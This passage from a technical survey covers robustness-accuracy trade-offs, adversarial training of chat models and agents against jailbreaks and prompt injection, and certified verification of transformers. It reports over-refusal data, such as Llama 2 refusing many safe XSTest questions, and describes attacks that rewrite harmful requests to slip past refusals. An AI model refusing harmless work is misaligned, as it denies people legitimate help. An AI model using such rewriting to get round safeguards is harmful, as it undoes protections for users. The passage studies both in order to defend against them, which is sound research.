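The theorem applies only when p is at least 0.5 and below 1, and ε is at least 2η. If the strong feature were always right (p = 1), a classifier could rely on it alone and lose nothing. A weaker attacker may also do little harm. With ε = 0.015, the average of the weak features would still have the right sign 93% of the time. Even when the conditions hold, the unavoidable loss in this example is only about five points of clean accuracy, because a classifier that uses just the strong feature gets 95% with or without an attack.

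Kumano and colleagues proved a similar result for their one-layer linear transformer, which learns each task from examples in the prompt. Suppose the strong feature is 20 times as large as each weak one and right 95% of the time, while the weak ones are always right. Averaged over prompts, the ordinary model labels every query correctly when there are more than 20 weak features. The adversarially trained model mislabels the 5% of queries where the strong feature is wrong when there are fewer than 360 weak features. It also needs more examples in the prompt to match the ordinary model's clean accuracy.

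### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, object that the classes in this task overlap, because the weak features are normally distributed and any combination of them can occur with either label. They prove that the conflict disappears if inputs with different labels are always at least 2r apart. Their proof uses a rule that gives each input the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves an input by less than r, the input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same.

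Yang and colleagues then measured four collections of images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Attacks on CIFAR-10 usually change each value by at most 0.031. The closest two training images with different labels differ by 0.212 in at least one value, so attacks could be more than three times as large before they could make two such images identical. The margin was narrowest for photographs of house numbers, where the attacks are the same size but the closest such pair differed by only 0.094, even after three duplicate or noisy images were removed.

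These distances come from a finite sample, and the nearest-class rule assumes that the classifier knows every image that could belong to each class. So the theorem shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not that training can find it. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was accurate and robust on the images it was trained on, but much less so on new ones. It correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and 93.5% of them under attack, compared with 83.5% and 43.5% for test images. An ordinary network correctly classified 93.8% of clean test images.

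Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, recovered some of the lost accuracy on ordinary inputs. Yang and colleagues combined it with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the model's output. On images of house numbers, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by less than a point, to 86.4%, so most of the gap with the ordinarily trained network remained.

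A result about linear classifiers helps explain why robustness might need more data. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers two classes that a straight line can separate, so any line between them gives perfect clean accuracy. But if the attack is as large as the gap between the classes allows, only one line is also perfectly robust. To find it, a learner needs examples near the edges of both classes, and it needs more of them as the number of features grows.

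In one experiment, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on handwritten digits. The advantage shrank as they added images, and eventually the ordinarily trained networks did better. This is some evidence against the view that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy only because data is scarce, since one might then expect the loss to shrink with more data. The loss could still shrink with datasets larger than these, because robust learning may need far more examples than ordinary learning.

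### What the arguments mean for text

Spam filters fit the example of Tsipras and colleagues fairly well. A filter can use many weak cues, such as greetings, punctuation and word choice, and a spammer can change all of them. Stronger cues, such as the request for money, are harder to remove without ruining the fraud. If the strong cues aren't enough to classify every message correctly, a filter that ignores the weak ones will make more mistakes on ordinary messages.

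For chat models, the number of changed words is a poor measure of distance. "Kill a Python process" and "kill a person" are almost the same text but need opposite answers. Robustness and accuracy still need not conflict, because an attacker who turns one request into the other has also changed the right answer. If the perturbation set contains only changes that preserve the right answer, a model that answers every text correctly is also robust.

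Requests are harder to handle when the right answer depends on something outside the text. A security researcher and a criminal can send the same question with the same stated purpose. That purpose is then like a weak feature, useful on ordinary requests but easy for an attacker to fake. A model that ignores it will refuse some genuine researchers, and training can't prevent this if the model has only the text.

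Relaxed attacks can also make robustness conflict with answering harmless requests where real attacks would not. The small balls used in continuous adversarial training (CAT) seldom reach another token, so the balls around harmful and harmless requests should rarely overlap. By Yang and colleagues' argument, some model could then refuse everything in the harmful balls and still answer the harmless requests. Hu and colleagues, however, limited only the number of search steps, not the distance. With unlimited steps, the attack could turn the embeddings of a harmful request into those of any harmless request of the same length, so a model that resisted it completely would have to refuse all of those harmless requests.

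### Measuring refusals of harmless requests

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use words with two meanings, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others involve figures of speech, video games, definitions or historical events. It also contains 200 unsafe questions, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, to catch models that answer everything.

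The researchers read the replies themselves and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which a model refuses but also gives some answer. In 2023, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Removing its system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation, cut these rates to 14% and 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%. Röttger and colleagues attribute most of the problem to lexical overfitting, excessive sensitivity to particular words.

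Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace refusals of harmless prompts to the training data. Developers train models to refuse by pairing harmful requests with refusals, but those requests also contain harmless wording, which the model can learn to treat as a sign that it should refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) also notes that stronger training against toxic prompts can raise refusals of prompts that merely look toxic.

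Adversarial training may add new triggers of this kind, because attacks disguise harmful requests in wording that ordinary users also use, and fictional framing is a common example. In *CHASE*, whose results fit this explanation, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to rewrite harmful requests, then trained a Llama 3.1 model to refuse the rewrites. Across five held-out attacks, the average harmfulness score of the replies fell by 43.2%. The defended model refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it refused more of the safe questions in XSTest, mainly those involving fiction and role-play.

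The perfect record on ordinary requests is weaker evidence than it looks, because those requests came from Alpaca, which also supplied the harmless training examples. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversations with several turns, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, a drop that measuring only refusals of ordinary requests would have missed.

### Knowledge survives better than compliance

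Hu and colleagues tested distributional adversarial training (DAT) for its effects on compliance with harmless requests and on general ability. They measured ability with MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and ARC, a test of school science questions divided into an easier and a harder set.

| Score (%) | XSTest compliance | MMLU | ARC, easier | ARC, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters, no defence | 66.0 | 63.8 | 81.5 | 53.0 |
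| CAT | 46.4 | 63.7 | 81.0 | 52.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 45.6 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 51.3 |
| Diffusion prompts without continuous attacks | 53.6 | 64.4 | 82.3 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 46.4 | 63.9 | 81.3 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters, no defence | 74.8 | 78.9 | 86.2 | 61.9 |
| CAT | 54.4 | 78.7 | 85.6 | 60.7 |
| MixAT with GCG | 38.8 | 77.8 | 86.2 | 61.9 |
| DAT | 46.4 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 58.4 |

On Llama 3, DAT left the MMLU score almost unchanged, but compliance with safe questions fell by almost 20 points (49 of 250 questions). Multiple-choice tests are bad at detecting this kind of damage. Their questions rarely look dangerous, and they are usually scored by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers, so the model has no way to refuse.

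DAT reduced Llama 3's compliance no more than CAT did, although it made the model far more robust to the inpainting attack. On Qwen, DAT reduced compliance by 8 points more than CAT did, and the score on the easier science questions fell by 4.6 points. This may be partly because DAT used 40 attack steps for Qwen, compared with 20 for Llama 3, and gave less weight to preserving ordinary behaviour.

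The undefended Llama 3 complied with 66% of the safe questions here, but with 98% in the *MixAT* experiments. Differences in scoring could produce this gap. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses only 50 XSTest prompts and detects refusals by matching keywords. Compliance scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and a score means little without the undefended model's score on the same test. *VanillaBench* (2026) raises the same problem for image classifiers. When a paper reports a clean accuracy of 84% and no baseline, readers can't tell whether the defense lowered accuracy by two points or ten.

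A single pair of scores also doesn't show the range of trade-offs a developer can choose from. Hu and colleagues retrained Llama 3 with different numbers of attack steps and different weights on ordinary behaviour, then plotted each model's compliance on XSTest against its resistance to inpainting. The useful settings, those that no other setting beat on both measures, form a trade-off curve. DAT's curve lay above those of CAT and MixAT throughout. At compliance close to the original model's, DAT was still about as robust as the earlier methods.

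That last comparison is less favourable to DAT than it sounds, because CAT and MixAT stopped inpainting on only 12% and 23% of behaviours in the main experiment. If DAT only matches them when it keeps nearly all of the original compliance, most of its extra resistance to inpainting depends on accepting more refusals. The curve also uses the attack closest to DAT's own training data, so it may look different for other attacks.

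Agents can lose much more performance on ordinary tasks than chat models do. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports how well two models completed 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a test of tool-using agents, before and after training against prompt injection. The training used two sets of attacks, RL-Hammer and PISmith. For each set, one version of the model learned to copy fixed answers, and another learned by reinforcement from its own attempts.

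| Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Before | Fixed answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, RL-Hammer attacks | 61.9 | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, PISmith attacks | 61.9 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, RL-Hammer attacks | 40.2 | 15.5 | 29.9 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, PISmith attacks | 40.2 | 16.5 | 25.8 |

Reinforcement learning preserved more ability than training the model to copy answers from another source in all four comparisons, possibly because it changes the model's usual behavior less. It almost eliminated the loss in one case, but the Llama model still became unable to complete at least a quarter of the tasks it could complete before.

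### Mixing in ordinary data

The simplest way to limit the drop in performance on ordinary inputs is to keep training on them. Tsipras and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by using ordinary inputs for half of each batch.

| CIFAR-10, pixel changes up to 8/255 | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.2 | 0.0 |
| Half clean, half attacked | 84.7 | 37.6 |
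| Attacked only | 79.6 | 41.9 |

Training with clean images recovered about five points of clean accuracy but lowered robustness by about four points. This mostly shifts the balance between accuracy and robustness rather than removing the trade-off.

Chat models usually train on far more harmless data than harmful data. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) lists 150,000 harmless examples and 4,500 harmful ones for latent adversarial training, and 200,000 and 500 for CAT. Both methods still cause many refusals on XSTest. Perhaps the kind of harmless example matters more than the number, because ordinary conversations contain few requests that resemble dangerous ones and so teach the model little about telling the two apart. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the Circuit Breakers defence kept Llama 3's compliance at 67.2%, but its training included XSTest itself, so the result doesn't show that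 it would do as well on new questions of the same kind.

### Penalising drift from the original model

Another option is to penalise the model for changing its behaviour on harmless requests. Let $p_0$ be the original model's probabilities for the next token and $p_\theta$ those of the model in training. The penalty is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_v p_0(v)\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

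over harmless requests, where v runs over the possible tokens. Suppose the original model starts an answer with probability 0.9 and a refusal with probability 0.1. If training changes both to 0.5, the penalty is 0.37. If it swaps them, the penalty is 1.76. An unchanged model pays nothing.

Hu and colleagues used this penalty instead of CAT's usual training on reference answers, for both DAT and their version of CAT, after early experiments suggested it gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness. The penalty also preserves refusals that the original model already makes, so it can't correct them. It protects only the kinds of request it covers, which may be why compliance on XSTest still fell by 20 points.

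Chen and colleagues apply the penalty while subjecting harmless requests to the same perturbations as harmful ones. This should make it harder for the model to learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever its activations are perturbed. In the tests described earlier, refusals of harmless requests still rose on Qwen and Llama 3, though less than with targeted latent training. The two methods also search for perturbations differently, so the penalty may not fully explain the smaller increase.

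Some of the remaining trade-off depends on how far training pushes the model to refuse. Xhonneux and colleagues flattened CAT's loss beyond certain thresholds to stop it from dominating. Fu and Wang chose less strict thresholds to preserve usefulness, while Hu and colleagues removed the thresholds because this improved robustness.

A developer can also adjust refusals after training. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) builds on the observation that when a model wrongly refuses, tokens that would begin a proper answer are often still among its likely next tokens. The method compares the model's predictions under system prompts with different levels of caution, then raises or lowers the probability of refusing. Averaged over five datasets, it cut refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% and raised refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%. The tests did not establish whether an attacker could exploit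 the adjustment.

### Learning how to weight the perturbations

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, report better robustness without a loss of clean accuracy. They study classifiers such as BERT, with perturbations of the embeddings. When the steps of the attack are small, the loss on a perturbed text is approximately

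$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2$$

where $\delta_t$ is the change made in step t and α is the step size. The first term is the ordinary loss. Each $\delta_t$ is α times the gradient, so the second term is large where the loss is steep, and training on perturbed text in effect asks for a flatter loss. Larger steps give this second term more weight. In the experiments, they raised robustness and lowered clean accuracy, until training stopped converging.

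Zhu and colleagues give each step its own weight and adjust the weights during training to make the combined perturbation as harmful as possible. They fix the overall balance between the two terms in advance, at the value the underlying method implies. The learned weights therefore determine how much each step contributes to the perturbation, but do not set the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

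The table gives results for BERT on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. TextFooler is an attack that replaces words with synonyms, PGD is the multi-step training method of Mądry and colleagues, and TA-VAT adapts the perturbation to each token.

| | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92.3 | 8.1 |
| PGD | 89.1 | 13.0 |
| PGD with learned weights | 89.0 | 16.1 |
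| TA-VAT | 91.4 | 11.9 |
| TA-VAT with learned weights | 91.5 | 18.5 |
| PGD with learned weights and TextFooler examples | 92.7 | 52.5 |

Adding learned weights to the training hardly changed clean accuracy, and the paper's claim refers to this comparison. Compared with plain BERT, the PGD version lost 3.3 points and the TA-VAT version lost 0.8 points, or about seven of the 872 test sentences. On a question-answering task, the TA-VAT version was slightly more accurate than plain BERT. But on both tasks it still got more than four in five inputs wrong under TextFooler, so its robustness improved only a little.

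The last row is the most encouraging for a defender with a fixed list of attacks. When Zhu and colleagues added texts altered by TextFooler to the training data, the classifier became much more robust and lost no clean accuracy. They treat such examples as a leak of information about the attack. That is a fair objection when the aim is to resist unknown attacks, but a defender who already knows the attack can use the examples freely. Tamber and colleagues likewise describe adversarial training of their text-scoring models as frequently "win-win", although many of their attacks still succeeded.

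## How can one prove that no attack in a class succeeds?

Attacks can show that a model fails, but only a certificate can prove that no permitted change to an input alters the model's answer.

The program that looks for such proofs is a verifier. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which the verifier finds a proof. True robust accuracy is the share that the model labels correctly under every permitted change, and it is usually impossible to compute. For attacks that stay inside the perturbation set,

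$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under any tested attack}$$

Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 texts correctly and still labels 80 correctly under an attack, and a verifier proves that no attack in the class can succeed on 60 of those. The number of texts that withstand every attack in the class is then between 60 and 80. For each of the 20 texts that withstood the attack but have no proof, either the attack or the verifier was too weak, and these results don't show which.

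The same order holds for distances. The largest radius that a verifier can certify around an input is at most the true radius, which is at most the radius of any successful attack. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) uses this order to check its software, since a certified radius larger than that of a successful attack would mean the program has a bug.

A certificate shows that a model's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a model that is confidently wrong about an input can have a certificate for its wrong answer. Certified accuracy therefore counts only inputs that the model labels correctly.

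### Soundness and false alarms

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim. It is complete if it also settles every case, either by proving the claim or by finding a change to the input that makes the model fail. Complete verification is NP-complete even for simple networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

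Most practical verifiers therefore stay sound and give up completeness. They replace the exact set of possible outputs with a larger set that contains it and is easier to describe. If every output in the larger set gives the right label, so does every output the model can produce. If some outputs in the larger set give the wrong label, the verifier cannot certify the model, which is a false alarm if the model cannot produce any of those outputs.

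### Bound propagation

Most verifiers for transformers work by bound propagation. They start with the range of values each input number can take, then compute a range for every number in the network, layer by layer. At the output, they compute a lower bound on the margin, which is the score of the right class minus the highest other score. If this bound is positive, no permitted change to the input can alter the label.

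Suppose a tiny network has one input x between −1 and 1 and a margin of x + 1.5 − ReLU(x). The margin is lowest at x = −1, where it is 0.5, so the label never changes. Interval bound propagation, the simplest version of the method, keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each value. It bounds x + 1.5 between 0.5 and 2.5 and ReLU(x) between 0 and 1, so its lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The negative bound is a false alarm, because it combines x = −1 in the first term with x = 1 in the second.

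Linear bounds avoid this mistake by keeping track of x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2. The margin is therefore at least

$$x + 1.5 - \frac{x+1}{2} = \frac{x}{2} + 1$$

which is never below 0.5. The proof succeeds, and in this case the bound is exact. When the verifier needs a lower bound on ReLU(x) instead, it has a choice, because every line αx with α between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU(x).

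The best-known method of this kind is CROWN. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) extended it to arbitrary network structures in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. Their software derives linear bounds automatically, much as standard machine-learning libraries compute gradients.

### Why attention is hard to bound

A simple network multiplies uncertain numbers only by fixed weights, but an attention layer also multiplies them by each other. A changed word can affect both a query and a key, and the graph of their product is a curved surface that no single plane matches. The softmax then applies exponentials and a division, and the model multiplies the resulting attention weights by the values, which are also uncertain. The output at each position also depends on every position in the text.

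Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built the first verifier for transformers by placing one plane below each product and one above it. If a number q from the query lies between $l_q$ and $u_q$, and a number k from the key lies between $l_k$ and $u_k$, then

$$l_k q + l_q k - l_q l_k \;\le\; qk \;\le\; u_k q + l_q k - l_q u_k$$

The lower bound holds because $q - l_q$ and $k - l_k$ are never negative, so their product isn't either. The upper bound follows in the same way from $(q-l_q)(u_k-k) \ge 0$.

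For q in [1, 3] and k in [2, 4], the bounds are

$$2q + k - 2 \;\le\; qk \;\le\; 4q + k - 4$$

At q = 2 and k = 3, the planes give bounds of 5 and 7 on the product, which is 6. Intervals would only place it between 2 and 12. The verifier treats the division in the softmax as multiplication by a reciprocal, so the same planes work there. It bounds the exponential and the reciprocal with straight lines.

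Tracking how every position depends on every other takes a lot of computation. Shi and colleagues reduced it by expressing the bounds in attention layers directly in terms of the few changed words. On small models, their method took about 25 seconds, compared with 140 to 180 for the full calculation, and the certified radii were almost the same.

The tested transformers have one to three layers and classify reviews as positive or negative. The attacker may move the embedding of one word by a limited distance in any direction. The table shows averages over ten correctly classified texts per model, using Euclidean distance. The last column gives the distance to the nearest real word that would change the label.

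| | Certified radius, intervals | Certified radius, linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, 1 layer | 0.0003 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp reviews, 2 layers | 0.0000002 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp reviews, 3 layers | below 0.000000001 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| Film reviews, 1 layer | 0.0003 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| Film reviews, 2 layers | 0.0000004 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| Film reviews, 3 layers | below 0.000000001 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

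The radius that interval bounds can certify shrinks by roughly a factor of 1,000 with each layer, which makes them useless for transformers that have had only ordinary training. Linear bounds do far better but also weaken with depth. The distance to the nearest word that changes the label is almost the same with one layer as with three, so the shrinking certified radius probably reflects looser bounds more than weaker models. These distances don't prove this, because a point that matches no word might change the label at a shorter distance. Shi and colleagues left out large pre-trained models such as BERT because they considered them too hard to verify tightly.

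### Exact verification with a different attention layer

Changing the model so that an exact method works is another way to avoid false alarms. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) replaced softmax with sparsemax, which also turns scores into weights that add up to one but consists of straight pieces. For scores of 0.4 and 0, sparsemax gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If two scores differ by one or more, the higher one gets all the weight.

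An optimisation solver can represent these pieces exactly, using yes-or-no variables to indicate which piece applies. It then searches for the smallest input change that makes the model fail. Liao and colleagues used this method on small models that predict from recent driving data whether a car is about to leave its lane. The transformers were generally more accurate than simple networks of similar size but tended to be less robust. An incomplete verifier could not have shown that they were less robust, because a smaller certified radius might only have meant that transformers are harder to analyse.

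### Combining two planes

Starting from the opposite corners of the box gives a second pair of valid planes, in addition to the pair from Shi and colleagues. In the example with q in [1, 3] and k in [2, 4], the new upper bound is 2q + 3k − 6. At q = 3 and k = 2, where the true product is 6, the original upper plane gives 10 and the new one gives 6. At q = 1 and k = 4, where the product is 4, the original plane is exact and the new one gives 8.

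Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two in a method they call BuFFeT. If $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the two upper planes, the tighter bound at each point is the lower of them:

$$\min(U_1, U_2) = U_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(U_1 - U_2)$$

This surface has a fold in it, and carrying folds through many layers would take exponentially more time. But verifiers already know how to bound a ReLU from below with a line αx. Making this replacement gives a single plane again:

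$$(1-\alpha)\,U_1 + \alpha\,U_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

A mixture of the two planes can give a tighter bound than either plane alone when the same change to the text changes both q and k. Suppose q = 2 + t and k = 3 − t, where t lies between −1 and 1.

| | As a function of t | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| True product | 6 + t − t² | 6.25 |
| Original plane, 4q + k − 4 | 7 + 3t | 10 |
| New plane, 2q + 3k − 6 | 7 − t | 8 |
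| Mixture with α = 3/4 | 7 | 7 |

The best α depends on what the rest of the network does with the product. BuFFeT therefore uses gradient descent to adjust the α of every product, much as *Fast and Complete* (2020) does for the ReLU units of ordinary networks. The search tries to raise the lower bound on the margin and stops once the bound is positive. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so any proof it finds is sound, though a poor search may fail to verify some robust inputs.

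Liu and colleagues also tried a faster version that picks one plane for each product, using the range of $U_1 - U_2$. According to their published formulas, this range is always symmetric around zero (from −4 to 4 in the example). It would then give no basis for choosing between the planes, so the results may depend on details of the program.

The experiments covered ten review classifiers. Eight were transformers with one, two, three or six layers, each trained on either film reviews or Yelp reviews. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a four-layer compressed form of BERT. Each model had 140 verification tasks, and in every task the attacker could move the embedding of one word.

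On one-layer models, BuFFeT did about as well as the verifier of Shi and colleagues. On six-layer models, the search certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as that verifier's, and the faster rule up to 1.8 times. For TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. These are best-case gains, but the search gave a smaller radius than the older verifier in only one task.

In experiments by Shi and colleagues, which used the same measure of distance as BuFFeT, going from one layer to two cut the certified radius on Yelp reviews by a factor of about 3.5. So even the largest improvement roughly makes up for one extra layer. The search is also slow. On film reviews, it took an average of 974 seconds to find the certified radius for a six-layer model, compared with 11 for the older verifier and 13 for the faster rule.

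### Solving the softmax step exactly

BuFFeT tightens the bounds on products. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, improve the softmax step that follows. At that point a verifier knows a range $[\ell_j, u_j]$ for the attention score $s_j$ of each of K tokens. It also has a coefficient $c_j$ for each token, which describes how attention to that token affects the margin. It needs the lowest possible value of

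$$\frac{\sum_j c_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

This is a weighted average of the coefficients. Raising a token's score pulls the average towards that token's coefficient. To minimize the average, an attacker should raise the scores of tokens with coefficients below the final average as much as possible, and lower all the others as much as possible. The final average isn't known in advance, but if the tokens are sorted from lowest to highest coefficient, the raised ones must come first. There are only K + 1 ways to split the sorted list into raised and lowered tokens, so the verifier can try them all. With 16 tokens, it checks 17 cases instead of the 65,536 combinations of lowest and highest scores.

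Take three tokens with scores between 0 and 1 and coefficients −1, 0 and 1.

| Tokens with score 1 (the others have 0) | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Coefficient −1 | −0.364 |
| Coefficients −1 and 0 | −0.267 |
| All three | 0 |

The exact minimum is −0.364. A verifier that bounds each softmax output separately gets −0.576 + 0.155 = −0.421, because it combines the largest possible weight on the token with coefficient −1 and the smallest possible weight on the token with coefficient 1. No input can produce both weights, since the middle token would need a score of 0 for the first and 1 for the second. If the rest of the network adds 0.4 to the margin, the exact method certifies the input with a margin of 0.036, while the separate bounds fail to certify it even though it is robust.

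Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the method on small attention models that classify MNIST images of handwritten digits. Each image is cut into 16 patches that serve as tokens. The attacker may change every pixel by a limited amount, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The percentages cover only images that the model labels correctly without an attack.

| | Largest pixel change | Certified by CROWN (%) | Certified with Vertex-Softmax (%) |
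|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros against ones | 0.02 | 73.8 | 91.6 |
| Zeros against ones | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| Zeros against ones | 0.05 | 0.2 | 26.0 |
| All ten digits | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| All ten digits | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The gain on two digits is large. With ten digits, the verifier has to rule out nine wrong labels instead of one, and it still fails on most images. The low rates don't mean that these models are easy to fool, because many of the failed proofs may be for images on which no attack in the class would succeed.

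Adding the layers that normally follow attention makes certification harder still. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, a model with a complete transformer block labelled 70.8% of images correctly. At a pixel change of 0.02, CROWN certified 5.6% of all images, and using the better of CROWN and Vertex-Softmax for each wrong label raised this to 14.0%. On greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, combining the two methods in the same way raised the certified share from 0.4% to 2.6% at a pixel change of 0.01, a third of the usual size for attacks on CIFAR-10.

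No sound method that uses only the score ranges and the coefficients can do better than Vertex-Softmax. Doing better requires information that the ranges leave out, such as which scores move together. If the first and third tokens in the example always had the same score, their contributions would cancel and the average would always be 0, well above −0.364. A method that optimises bounds across the whole network can use some of this information. On one attention block, it certified 41.0% of images at a pixel change of 0.03, compared with 33.7% for Vertex-Softmax, but at 0.05 it certified 6.7%, compared with 16.3% for Vertex-Softmax.

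The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but the large experiments used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds. Rounding could turn a slightly negative bound into a positive one. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi checked the Fashion-MNIST results at 0.02 and found no certified margin below 0.0001, so rounding is unlikely to have affected these results. A strict proof would need a version of the program that always rounds in the safe direction.

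### Training models that are easier to certify

Better verifiers help only if a model is robust and its bounds are tight enough to show it. According to Xu and colleagues, most normally trained models had certified accuracy close to zero under word substitutions. Certified training tries to fix this by using the verifier's bounds during training. Adversarial training approaches the worst-case loss from below, and certified training approaches it from above:

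$$L_{\text{found by attack}} \;\le\; L_{\text{worst case}} \;\le\; L_{\text{from bounds}}$$

To compute the loss on the right, the training program takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. Suppose the correct class scores between 1 and 3 and the only other class scores between 0 and 2. The program computes the loss for scores of 1 and 2, which give the correct class a probability of only 27%, even if no single input produces both scores. If training brings this loss low enough, the input has a certificate. Training can lower the loss by making the model more robust or by making it easier to analyse.

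Computing each bound with intervals takes only about two passes through the network, one for the lowest values and one for the highest. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) used these bounds to train text classifiers, none of them transformers, to resist changed words and letters. Training started with the ordinary loss alone, then gradually shifted three quarters of the weight to the loss from the bounds.

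Loose bounds can reduce accuracy here, because training penalizes the model for outputs that it would never have produced. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) describes a remedy called SABR, which propagates smaller boxes through the network during training and improves both clean and certified accuracy. Training on a smaller box does not prove robustness over the full perturbation set, so a verifier has to check the finished model.

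Xu and colleagues applied certified training with linear bounds to a transformer that classifies film reviews. The attacker changes the text itself, replacing up to six words with synonyms from a fixed list. For a text of 20 words with eight synonyms each, this allows more than 10 billion versions. The verifier doesn't have to try them all, because its final bound on the margin is linear in the embeddings. Each replacement therefore lowers the bound by a fixed amount, regardless of which other words are replaced. The verifier only needs to find the worst synonym for each word and then the six most damaging replacements.

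### Limiting how fast the output can change

Bound propagation has to analyse each input separately. A Lipschitz bound covers all inputs at once. A network has Lipschitz bound L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. If m is the margin between the two highest scores, no change of Euclidean length up to

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can alter the label. With scores of 3.0 and 1.6 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.99. With L = 100, it is 0.0099. Once L is known, a certificate needs only a single pass through the model.

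For networks without attention, multiplying the bounds of the individual layers gives a valid L, and developers can keep it small by limiting each layer's weights. Standard attention has no such bound over all possible inputs. Suppose, for example, that a simplified attention layer has three tokens, a, s and −s, each a single number that serves as its own query, key and value. Near a = 0, the output at the first token changes (1 + 2s²)/3 times as fast as a. This factor is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, so no single L works for every s.

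A developer can get around this by limiting the size of the tokens or by replacing parts of the transformer. One replacement computes attention scores from the squared distance between tokens, but according to Brau and colleagues, its Lipschitz bound gets worse for longer inputs. *CertViT* (2023) converts pre-trained vision transformers to this kind of attention. *LipShiFT* (2025) replaces self-attention with an operation that shifts information between neighbouring parts of the image and has a Lipschitz bound of 1.

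Depth is another obstacle because each transformer block normally adds its result to its input, which can double the Lipschitz bound even when the block's own bound is 1. After 24 such additions, the bound could be about 17 million. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average, which avoids the doubling if the block's bound is 1. They also limited the weights after every training step and removed layer normalisation, which rescales activations and can greatly amplify small differences.

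They trained language models with 145 million parameters and measured how often the models predicted the next token correctly.

| | Lipschitz bound | Next token correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits on the weights | 10 | 21.2 |
| Looser limits | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 |
| Loosest limits, four times as much text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 |
| Ordinary model | none | 39.4 |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to certify anything useful. The model's real sensitivity is probably far lower, since its largest activation on a big batch of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. But a certificate must be based on a bound the developer can prove.

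Newhouse and colleagues attacked two simple CIFAR-10 image classifiers, each with a clean accuracy of about 45%, but did not attack these language models. As the attacks grew stronger, the network with a Lipschitz bound of 15 lost accuracy more slowly than the one with a bound of 7,619. A lower bound can therefore accompany real robustness, though there is still little evidence for transformers. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older type of image model.

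### How far certificates are from chat models

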